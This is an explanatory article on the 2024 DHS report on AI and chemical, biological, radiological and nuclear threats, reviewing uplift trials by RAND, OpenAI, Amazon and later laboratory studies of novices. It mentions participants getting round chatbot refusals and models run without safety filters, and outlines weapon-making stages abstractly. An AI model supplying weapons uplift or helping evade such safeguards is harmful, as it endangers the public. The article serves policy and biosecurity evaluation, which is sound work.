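# The 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats

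## The executive order, the office and the report's release

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sent President Joe Biden a 24-page report on how artificial intelligence might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biden had required the report in Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that he signed on 30 October 2023 and that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The report was written by the DHS Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD Office), a small office that normally works on radiation detectors, air samplers and police training. This account is based on officials' statements, other official documents and passages that journalists quoted from the report, not on the report itself.

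### What Biden asked for

In section 4.4 of *Executive Order 14110* (2023, Federal Register), Biden gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats and to consider how AI could help counter them. The section opens with "a particular focus on biological weapons", but the task covers all four kinds of threat.

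Biden's order required DHS to involve the Secretary of Energy and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in the evaluation. DHS also had to consult experts from the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, universities and "third-party model evaluators", meaning outside organisations that test companies' models. It could examine what models can do in this area only to guard against the threats, presumably because a careful study of what a model can teach about weapons is itself sensitive.

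The report to President Biden had to describe progress, assess which types of AI model may present CBRN risks to the United States, and recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing" the training, deployment, publication or use of those models. The recommendations had to cover requirements for safety evaluations and guardrails.

The phrase "types of AI model" covers both language models and design tools. A language model, such as ChatGPT, learns mainly from text, answers questions and follows instructions. A design tool learns from biological or chemical data and proposes or assesses molecules, proteins or genetic sequences. The security risk from either depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. Developers look for dangerous abilities partly by red teaming, which means testing a model by trying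 to make it produce harmful output.

The White House had treated biological models as a special case before DHS began work. Another part of Biden's 2023 order required the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of very large models. The interim threshold was 10^26 computing operations used in training, according to a tracker of the order by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

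Section 4.4 also gave work to agencies other than DHS. The Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biosecurity from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the White House science office had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. Both jobs concern biology, and only DHS was assigned chemical, radiological and nuclear threats under this section. That makes it more striking how little its report covers radiological and nuclear threats.

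### The voluntary commitments

In July 2023, leading AI developers began making safety promises to the White House, known as the voluntary commitments. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of that year and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), which also describes Biden's 2023 executive order as building on the commitments.

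Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who ran the CWMD Office, called the commitments a "springboard" for the report on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024), a group that brings together officials and AI experts. She said the companies had promised safety and security, and to look at high-risk matters such as chemical and biological threats. But the text was broad and gave developers no separate guidance on chemical and biological risks. In talking with the companies, she found that some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual safety teams, and some asked the government to check their models.

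She had seen something similar in the early 2000s, when she advised companies on internet advertising. Firms had agreed to regulate themselves to avoid legislation, but each applied the loose rules in its own way. She described the result as a race to the bottom in which everybody claimed to comply. For AI, she wanted to supply common standards early, while developers were still willing.

Callahan blamed the advertising episode on both loose standards and the lack of any real enforcement mechanism, but common guidelines address only the loose standards. When the podcast's host, Tammy Haddad, objected that nobody was judging the companies' performance, Callahan replied that voluntary commitments could have legal consequences. She declined to speak as a lawyer and did not say what the consequences would be.

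### The office that wrote the report

Congress established the CWMD Office on 21 December 2018 and merged into it an older office for detecting nuclear material and the department's Office of Health Affairs. Its head advises the Secretary on weapons of mass destruction. Callahan, a lawyer who had been assistant general counsel for privacy and cybersecurity at Disney, took the post in August 2023. She is the main public source on how the report came about, but she has a stake in it because her office produced it.

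The office mainly bought detection equipment in bulk, passed it to other parts of DHS and to state and local police, and trained people to use it. Most of its work did not involve language models. In October 2023 it had 56,000 personal radiation devices in the field, about 400 air samplers monitoring for biological agents, more than 230 employees and about 400 contractors, on a budget of roughly $400 million a year, as Government Executive reported in *Biden administration pleads for WMD office's salvation* (2023). Callahan described the office's role as "left of boom", meaning prevention, detection and training. After an attack, the FBI takes over, or the Energy Department if the weapon is radiological or nuclear.

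The office had some experience of using AI. In *Securing our Nation from WMDs*, her written testimony to a House subcommittee that March, Callahan (2024) mentioned its use in cargo screening, the monitoring of disease outbreaks and detection technology. Judging whether a chatbot could guide someone through making a weapon was different work, and for that the office relied heavily on the outside experts whom Biden had told DHS to consult.

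The law that created the office also set an end date for it. Under the U.S. Code section *Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, the office "shall terminate" five years after 21 December 2018. When Biden signed the 2023 order, the office that would write the report had 52 days left, and the report was due about four months after the office's scheduled end.

Congress first moved the office's termination date to 3 February 2024 in a stopgap funding bill. On 11 December 2023 the House voted 394 to 0 to extend the office for two years, according to *House moves to save DHS office, and hundreds of jobs, from elimination* (Government Executive, 2023). The Senate had still not acted when Callahan testified on 20 March 2024. According to Federal News Network's article on the hearing, lawmakers had wanted seven years but settled for two because of the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate.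 The article says the authorization expired in December, which leaves out the stopgap extension. Congress later tied the office's authorization to its funding, and by July 2024, according to Callahan, the termination was suspended.

Staff left because of the uncertainty while the AI evaluation was under way. The office lost 24 federal employees between October 2023 and February 2024, about a tenth of its workforce, including 12 in December alone. Callahan estimated the loss at more than 300 person-years of experience. She gave no breakdown by division, so it is unclear whether any of those who left had been working on the report. She told the podcast that the office was writing it "when we had the threat of termination", and that the finished work demonstrated the office's value. An office at risk of closure had a reason to show that it could take on a new and fashionable threat, but that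 does not mean it exaggerated the threat. Callahan said publicly that working on the report had left her less worried than before. The reprieve lasted about two years, until the spending bill for 2026, after which DHS divided the office's staff and functions among its other branches, as described in Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026).

### Why chemical and biological threats came first

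Biden asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the report deals mainly with chemical and biological ones. Callahan explained the choice in May 2024 in *DHS official*, an interview with FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, and again on the podcast. Both times, Callahan said that much chemical and biological knowledge is on the open internet, where developers can collect it as training data, while research on radiological and nuclear weapons is often on closed networks or in classified systems.

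Callahan was careful to separate this claim, about how far AI had advanced in each field, from a claim about danger. Chemical and biological risks "may not be higher", she told Haddad, but AI was probably further along there. The reasoning seems sound, since a language model can only pass on what it has learned or can work out, and one trained on the public web ought to be better at teaching chemistry than at explaining how to build a warhead. Whether that teaching gives anybody meaningful uplift over the web itself is a separate question that needs experiments.

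The other reason, Callahan said, was that the Energy Department had been asked for a parallel, classified report on nuclear threats, and DHS had ceded the subject to it. Callahan did not say who made the request. It does not come from section 4.4 of the 2023 order, which assigns the Energy Department no report of its own. The closest instruction in the order is in section 4.1(b), where Biden told the Secretary of Energy to develop tools for testing whether AI models produce output that amounts to a nuclear, biological, chemical or other hazard. In May 2024, when DHS had already finished its report, a department spokesperson told FedScoop that the effort to produce the nuclear report was "ongoing".

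Radiological weapons do not fit clearly into this arrangement. These devices spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and require far less expertise than a nuclear bomb. In the same interview, Callahan first described the Energy Department's report as dealing with "nuclear threats specifically", then said that DHS had left the "radiological or nuclear" question to that department. The spokesperson mentioned only nuclear threats. Because the Energy Department's report is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone examined radiological weapons in depth.

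Biden later made the split between the departments policy in a presidential memorandum on AI and national security. He told the Energy Department's nuclear security agency to lead the government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk, and to coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats across agencies. The Department of Energy describes these instructions in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*.

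### From fact sheet to full text

In section 4.4 of the 2023 order, Biden asked DHS only for a report to the President, though elsewhere in the order he told the Treasury to issue "a public report" on cybersecurity in banking. The administration could therefore decide how much of the DHS report to make public.

On Monday 29 April 2024, two days after the 180-day deadline, DHS announced that it had submitted the report and published a fact sheet with selected findings before the full report was public. The same day, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) listed the work among the actions that agencies had completed on schedule. One entry described the report as recommending ways to reduce the misuse of AI "to exacerbate chemical and biological threats". Another passage, quoted in Stanford HAI's tracker, named all four kinds of threat and added that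 the report also discussed how AI could help counter them.

Some coverage blurred the difference between the summary and the report. Nextgov's *AI could be tapped to design weapons of mass destruction, DHS warns* (2024) opened by saying that DHS had released a new report, although people outside government could read only the fact sheet. Callahan confirmed in May that only the fact sheet was available, and added that the President's advisers had recommended publishing the rest. The Stanford HAI tracker marked the requirement as implemented based on the selected findings. That was fair under its own rules, but the findings could show only that a report had gone to the President, not whether DHS had answered the questions Biden set.

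DHS released the full text about eight weeks after the fact sheet, but accounts disagree about the day. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, wrote that DHS completed the report in late April and made it public on Friday 21 June. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024), time-stamped 9 a.m. UTC on 24 June, describes the report as "made public Monday" and states that Bloomberg Government saw it first. Both could be right if DHS posted the file on Friday and announced it on Monday, after giving one outlet an early look, though neither article reports this.

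## The consultations and the published evidence in April 2024

DHS prepared the report mainly through consultations. On the Washington AI Network podcast, Callahan said that her office had spoken to every major developer of language models, and to allied countries, trade associations, think tanks and academics. Biden had told DHS to consult some of these groups, but his list did not include allies or trade associations. Callahan said the office then shared its findings with other federal agencies "extensively and repeatedly" to check that it had "the right lens". Staff of the AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had recently created to test AI models, also took part.

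Callahan gave talks at Georgia Tech in September 2024. The university's article *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day* names the White House science office as another collaborator. It also gives the report's title, which begins *Reducing the Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* and then lists all four kinds of threat.

There is no public sign that the CWMD Office ran experiments. When FedScoop asked Callahan whether the threat was present or still to come, she said that the office could look at how fast AI was developing and extrapolate. To describe what models could already do, she repeated a common comparison, that "they say" ChatGPT is like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder. If the office had test results, she would probably have mentioned them, unless she had to keep them secret. She also told the podcast that DHS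 had advised against government red teaming of private models, which would be surprising if the office had just done some.

Officials' statements and press coverage do not show which studies the report cites. DHS could have read two controlled trials with language models, a demonstration with a drug-discovery model and a classroom exercise with chatbots, all public by the end of January 2024.

### What researchers had published

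Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for new drugs, was preparing a conference presentation about misuse of its technology. Its researchers took a model that normally helps to find medicines and had it look for toxic molecules instead. It produced 40,000 in under six hours, according to Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022). *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) reported the results in a peer-reviewed journal and disclosed that two of its authors worked for the company. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes the work as a thought experiment that turned into a computational proof.

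The researchers had a list of predictions, and *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of cancer drug design, points out that nobody made or tested the molecules. The review seems right that the researchers showed how easily someone could redirect such a model but did not show that any particular molecule on the list was as toxic as predicted. They also did not measure uplift. Specialists ran a tool they already knew well, and nobody compared them with chemists working without it or with beginners. The work concerns design tools and is not evidence about chatbots.

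The classroom exercise did involve beginners. Soice and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, divided students and instructors without a scientific background into three groups of three or four. Each group spent an hour asking GPT-4 and other chatbots to guide them towards an agent that could cause a pandemic. The researchers found the answers worrying enough to publish, but described the work as a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records or repeated prompts. Its biggest weakness is that it had no control group, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. A group with only a search engine might have learned as much in the same hour. The students could also search the web on their own devices, so some of what they learned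 may not have come from chatbots.

Sandbrink (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that same month that it was still an open question whether chatbots taught this kind of material better than search engines. He thought current or future models had the potential to do so, because they can combine many sources, explain them to a non-expert and raise points the user did not know to ask about. To test this, researchers had to give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, and two groups published such trials in January 2024.

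In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research institute RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had twelve teams of three researchers play attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, and each of the other two had the internet and one of two unnamed chatbots.

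Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers combined each plan's biological and operational scores by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product. This gives uneven plans a lower score than an ordinary average would. Scores of 3 and 3 have the same ordinary average as scores of 5 and 1, but the first plan gets a 3 and the second gets only 2.2.

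Plans from teams with only the internet scored an average of 3.52, and those from teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30. No plan reached 7, the minimum for "satisfactory". One chatbot refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web. The other answered more freely, but some of its users said checking its answers slowed them down.

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams, all with chatbots. Two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all fifteen. The third team, which was skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, came first with 5.24. The researchers found from the chat logs that this team owed its score to diligent reading of published research rather than to help from the chatbot. Only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the group discussion that cut the other plans'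 scores by more than half a point on average.

The trial covered only planning and used language models available in summer 2023, all with safeguards. The researchers used no classified information. They wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND made a stronger claim in its press release, that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor (quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by Walsh, 2024, a critic of both trials).

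At the end of the month, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described OpenAI's trial of its own model, GPT-4, with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other 25 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

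On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Scores for completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively, although OpenAI suspected that this was partly because chatbots tend to write long answers. People with GPT-4 were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. None of the gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

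The gap between experts and students is hard to interpret. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get past its refusals. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their model refused less. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended.

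Walsh objected that OpenAI had tested a single scenario, so the results might not generalise. That does not fit OpenAI's description, in which each of the five tasks involved a different biological agent and process, though five tasks is still not many. His other objection to the design seems stronger. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones in that category, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI defended the rule by arguing that failing a basic step would prevent success later. That is reasonable for judging whether a plan would work, but the rule hides partial gains in knowledge.

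Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested whether anyone could carry out a plan in a laboratory, and both had reasons to think that this is the harder part. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that a global database recorded over 50 years. OpenAI found dangerous information easier to obtain online than it had expected, and inferred that laboratory access and expertise were the more likely obstacles. If so, a chatbot that can coach a beginner through laboratory work adds far more danger than one that only saves someone a few searches. Researchers at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory did not begin assessing a newer OpenAI model on laboratory tasks until July 2024 (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*).

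### How to read an uplift trial

In RAND's trial, teams without chatbots scored an average of 0.22 points higher than teams with them, with a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 64 of every 100 such trials. This is not the same as a 64% probability that chatbots make no difference.

A more useful question is how much uplift the trial could have missed. Mouton and colleagues reported a t-value of −0.49, which is the gap divided by its standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary from one repeat of the trial to the next. Dividing 0.22 by 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With so few teams, a 95% confidence interval extends a little over two standard errors either side of the result:

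−0.22 ± (2.2 × 0.45) ≈ −1.2 to +0.8

The scores are consistent with chatbots making plans more than a point worse, making no difference, or making them 0.8 points better. The non-significant result therefore does not show that chatbots gave no uplift. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a change of about one point but would have needed ten times as many teams to confirm a change of 0.22 points.

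The interval is still informative, because a gain of 0.8 would lift the average plan only from about 3.5 to 4.3, which is in the "problematic" band and well short of 7. On this evidence, the chatbots of summer 2023 probably did not turn poor plans into workable ones for teams like these, but they may have helped a little.

Individual teams also had a large effect on the result. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and scored 2.99, the lowest of the four. If that scenario is left out, the teams with chatbots trail the internet-only teams by 0.56 points instead of 0.22. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

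OpenAI's study had more participants, but critics disputed its statistics. OpenAI compared two groups on several measures across five tasks. Running many tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is likely to produce some false alarms, so OpenAI applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, for example, the threshold is 0.5%. None of the comparisons passed the corrected threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, without the correction.

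According to Walsh, the critics mainly objected that the correction was inappropriate and that without it GPT-4 would have counted as a potential aid to people making biological threats. Who is right depends on what OpenAI set out to ask. If it wanted to know on which of many tasks and measures GPT-4 helped, it was right to correct. If it wanted to know whether GPT-4 helped overall, a single test of total accuracy would have been enough, provided OpenAI had chosen that test before seeing the data. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, later argued for similar reasons that researchers should fix their criteria in advance.

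OpenAI itself gave the critics a good argument when it wrote that standard statistical methods mainly guard against false alarms, although missing a real effect may do far more harm in tests for dangerous abilities. However, OpenAI had used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and so make a gain easier to confirm. The gain among experts was probably real but small. OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as the level for concern and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again the differences were not statistically significant. It admitted that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

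### What consultation could add

Developers could tell DHS things that no published trial contained. They had models that the public could not use, such as OpenAI's research version of GPT-4, and may have had unpublished test results and a good idea of what their next models would do. Walsh noted that funding nonprofits or universities to run trials does not by itself give them access to unreleased or modified models. The office had to assess near-term as well as present risk, so it had a strong reason to ask the companies. The conversations also showed how differently companies were handling chemical and biological risks, which a trial of one model would not have revealed.

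The companies also had a reason to play down the danger, because DHS would be advising Biden on how to regulate their models. But they could gain from exaggerating it too, since a dangerous model sounds powerful and large companies can afford strict rules more easily than small ones. DHS therefore could not correct for bias by assuming that the risk was greater than developers claimed. Callahan said repeatedly that developers wanted to do the right thing, which may be true but is not evidence of what their models can do. Academics and outside evaluators gave DHS some check on the companies' claims, though a limited one where only the companies could run the models.

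Classified information might have added evidence about real attackers. RAND's study used researchers playing attackers, and OpenAI's used screened volunteers. Intelligence agencies may know whether real groups have tried to use AI for weapons, what those groups already know and where they get stuck. If they get stuck on finding information, even a modest chatbot could matter, but it would matter much less if they get stuck on equipment or laboratory skill. Callahan has not said whether classified material informed the report. Circulating the findings among agencies at least gave officials who had seen such material a chance to object.

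The evidence did not give DHS a firm basis for extrapolating. The two trials used different tasks and scoring scales, so nobody could combine their results into a trend, and Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models fell short of being useful to an attacker. Callahan's argument from the speed of AI progress was therefore a judgement, though a reasonable one. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the company's high-risk level for biological weapons. At the end of that year, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, that the risk had already risen.

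## Whether language models help people make chemical or biological weapons

DHS wrote in the report, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, that widespread access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by improving attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct" CBRN attacks. Callahan said on the Washington AI Network podcast of 1 July 2024 that "AI has not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier".

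### A forecast and a judgement about the present

Both statements can be true, because DHS was forecasting and Callahan was describing mid-2024. She wanted guardrails and guidance in place then, rather than in five years, when the risk might be greater. Her forecast was firmer than DHS's written one. DHS wrote that AI "may" create new risks, but she said on the podcast that it "is going to lower barriers to entry" for both well-meaning people and attackers.

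Her judgement about the present is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns creating a threat, which takes much more than reading about one. It could be correct even if a chatbot was giving good answers about dangerous biology in 2024.

Journalists soon described the risk with more certainty than DHS had. On 29 April, when only the fact sheet was public, Barr (2024), in *Emerging AI technologies make it easier for bad actors*, wrote for ABC News that new AI technologies "will make it easier" to carry out CBRN attacks, and the headline put the claim in the present tense. Bloomberg Government, which had seen the full text, quoted DHS's "may" accurately but began its article by stating that AI "can make it easier for adversaries to deploy catastrophic weapons". Anyone who read only the ABC headline would have thought that AI was already helping attackers, which is close to the opposite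 of what Callahan said in July. She complained on the podcast about the "fairly breathless language" in the headings of other reports and described hers as "clear eyed and not alarmist".

DHS was concerned about accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Barr also quoted a warning that gaps in the regulation of biological and chemical security, combined with growing use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, "both intentional and unintentional". Callahan told FedScoop that well-intentioned people could cause harm by accident.

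She described several ways a model might help an attacker. It could find known recipes, combine scattered facts into what she called a mosaic, or generate something new, which she regarded as the real change that ChatGPT had brought. A model probably adds least when finding known recipes, because a search engine already does that. It probably adds more when combining sources for a beginner, the advantage Sandbrink had described.

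### From an idea to a weapon

In their study of attack planning, Gupta and colleagues divided a chemical or biological attack into stages. An attacker has to choose an agent and a target, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent, put it into a usable form and release it, all without getting hurt or caught.

Callahan expected AI to help mainly at the beginning, with ideas and information, and saw the obstacles in the later stages, though she did not rate each stage in her interviews. "The physical creation of these threats remains hard," she told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, for the news site GZERO. Her office wanted guidance for AI developers and others to put obstacles at several of the many steps between an idea and its execution, so that an attacker who got past one might still fail at the next. She called this approach "pathway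 defeat".

Callahan's comparison of ChatGPT to an undergraduate biology student on the user's shoulder fits this view. An undergraduate can explain a textbook and find papers, but has seldom had to work out why a difficult experiment keeps failing. She added that people expected later models to be more like a graduate student, who spends years doing that. If they are, they would be more help with failed experiments.

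Callahan told FedScoop that a model could help someone search for a new chemical compound, but that this was mostly happening on a computer and not yet "in real life". She wanted to protect what she called the "digital to physical frontier", the line between a design or plan and an actual substance. She thought that something might cross it in three to five years, and added that it would still be hard, "hopefully". She gave the interview in May 2024, so her estimate covers mid-2027 to mid-2029. She did not explain how she arrived at it, and as of late 2026 it is too early to say that it was wrong.

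Two former officials whom Barr interviewed disagreed about how much to worry. Javed Ali, a former senior counterterrorism coordinator on the National Security Council, thought AI would help more with "research and theoretical design" than with making and deploying weapons, especially nuclear ones. He said it was unclear how far states or groups would use such tools, because they would still face technical and logistical hurdles. John Cohen, a former head of intelligence at DHS, was more worried. He said terrorists could use AI to get instructions for weapons, learn about targets and find the most disruptive way to deliver an attack.

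Cohen's examples are all information, so they do not contradict Ali's view that making the weapon is the harder part. But they suggest that language models could also help with delivery, since choosing a method is a planning problem, although carrying it out is not.

How much a chatbot helps an attacker depends on which step it helps with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 60% chance of producing a sound plan and then a 5% chance of making the weapon. The chance of doing both is 0.60 × 0.05, or 3%. A chatbot that made a sound plan certain would raise this to 5%. One that didn't help with planning but doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 6%, and more help in the laboratory could raise it further. If Callahan and Ali are right about the rest, a model that only helps with planning therefore soon reaches a limit on how much it can raise the attacker's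 chance of success.

Gupta and colleagues tested planning with many more people than RAND or OpenAI had in the studies available to DHS. They had 527 people without expert knowledge write attack plans for the four CBRN domains, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some with only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which people had used the model. The researchers counted a gain as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people writing a plan from scratch and for people improving an existing one.

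The model did not materially improve chemical or biological plans, and it had the least effect on biology of the four domains. Experts rated its teaching as at least expert level in 69% of the chemical plans and 19% of the biological ones, so people could apparently get good explanations from the model without writing much better plans.

In Amazon's test of one model, only radiological plans showed material uplift. That is awkward for DHS, which had left radiological weapons to the Energy Department, but one company's test of one model cannot show which domain is most at risk. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its filters and found on retesting that it no longer crossed the threshold. The threshold is strict. In chemistry, for instance, the model helped people improve the operational side of an existing plan, but that help did not meet the threshold.

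### What novices managed in a laboratory

In 2024, no published trial had kept beginners in a laboratory long enough to test Callahan's frontier. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran such a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence.

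The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet, without AI summaries in their search results. Participants received no instructions for the tasks and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. Staff who assessed the results did not know which group the samples came from.

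The trial's main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The p-value was 0.759, so the trial gives no evidence that the models helped people finish.

The model users did better in the cell-growing task, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. Hong and colleagues also split the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the model users than of the internet group reached each step except the last one in DNA assembly.

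The trial had only nine successes, too few to show much about whether models affect final completion. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the protocols turned out to be much harder. They later calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks only about 36% of the time.

They therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that language models make a beginner 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies in that range if the statistical model is right. Language models might therefore make success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely, though the researchers put the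 probability of some benefit at 85.5%.

On this evidence, Callahan was probably right about 2024. The models in the trial were a year newer than the ones she was describing and had no filters, yet they gave novices at best a modest benefit. Models available to the public in early 2024 probably gave less. The trial is weaker evidence about what she expected later, because its uncertainty interval includes effects large enough to worry a security official, and models have improved since.

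In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the effect. About a year after DHS forecast lower barriers, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model users would finish the core tasks. The actual rates were far lower, and the model users did no better than the internet group. DHS's forecast may still be right, but it relied mostly on expert predictions of uplift, and this result is a reason to be careful with them.

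Between the second week and the eighth, participants using the models came to see them as less helpful, while participants without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than a written explanation, as one would expect if the obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire through practice.

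In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) describe another explanation, which they and a colleague found by going back to the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and collaborated with RAND. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting any lab work.

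Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 of the 77 model users had made choices that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. The original count included all 56 users who had requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong materials and then used those. That count put the success rate at 21%, which made hands-on skill look like the main problem.

The 41% figure is probably too high for the group as a whole, since people who sorted out the right materials may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, the reanalysis changes how the trial bears on Callahan's frontier. Some participants failed on its digital side because the models gave them bad advice, which better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift,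 but no equivalent public trial of 2026 models appears to exist.

Others at SecureBio doubt that the difficulty of laboratory work was ever much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security specialists risk relying too heavily on inexperience as a safeguard. Hong and colleagues' results give this argument some support. More than half of the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive, a task the researchers had expected inexperience to make difficult, and five of them completed all three core tasks without a teacher.

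However, 71 others in the same group did not. The researchers also made the tasks easier than they would be for an attacker. They supplied a working laboratory and the materials, let people do the tasks separately rather than as one process, and did not require anyone to release anything. The trial left out most of the stages that Ali and Callahan thought hardest, which a beginner working alone would have to face.

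### How developers rate their own models

Developers must decide whether to release a model long before anyone can run an eight-week trial on it, so they rate its danger themselves. They publish thresholds and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) compared three of these schemes. Anthropic and Google asked mainly whether a model could help non-experts make and deploy weapons, although Google's thresholds covered only biological attacks and also considered help to experts. OpenAI's scale at the time ran from models that gave quicker access to public information to models that could plan and carry out a whole attack without human help.

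The ratings usually compare a model with a web search, as RAND and OpenAI did in their trials. Raman and colleagues proposed treating a gain of 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success, or in the accuracy of a plan, as an intolerable risk. The largest gain in Hong and colleagues' trial, for growing cells, was well below that at 13.5 points. But the internet-only baseline is getting harder to justify, because most people who search the web now do it with AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries to create an internet-only group.

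*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published by the Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the models did help. It means that a company treated its model as dangerous if it could not show that the model was safe. Anthropic said that its aim was "not alarmism".

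Test scores were one reason for the change. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments. Leading experts scored 22% on average on the parts they took, and the best models by early 2026 scored between 55% and 61%. Novices using models scored only 28%. Part of the gap between these novices and the best models may come from differences between the models, but novices probably also get much less out of a model because they ask poor questions or fail to recognise wrong answers. A company that rates a model by the model's own score is therefore measuring something closer to what an expert could do with it.

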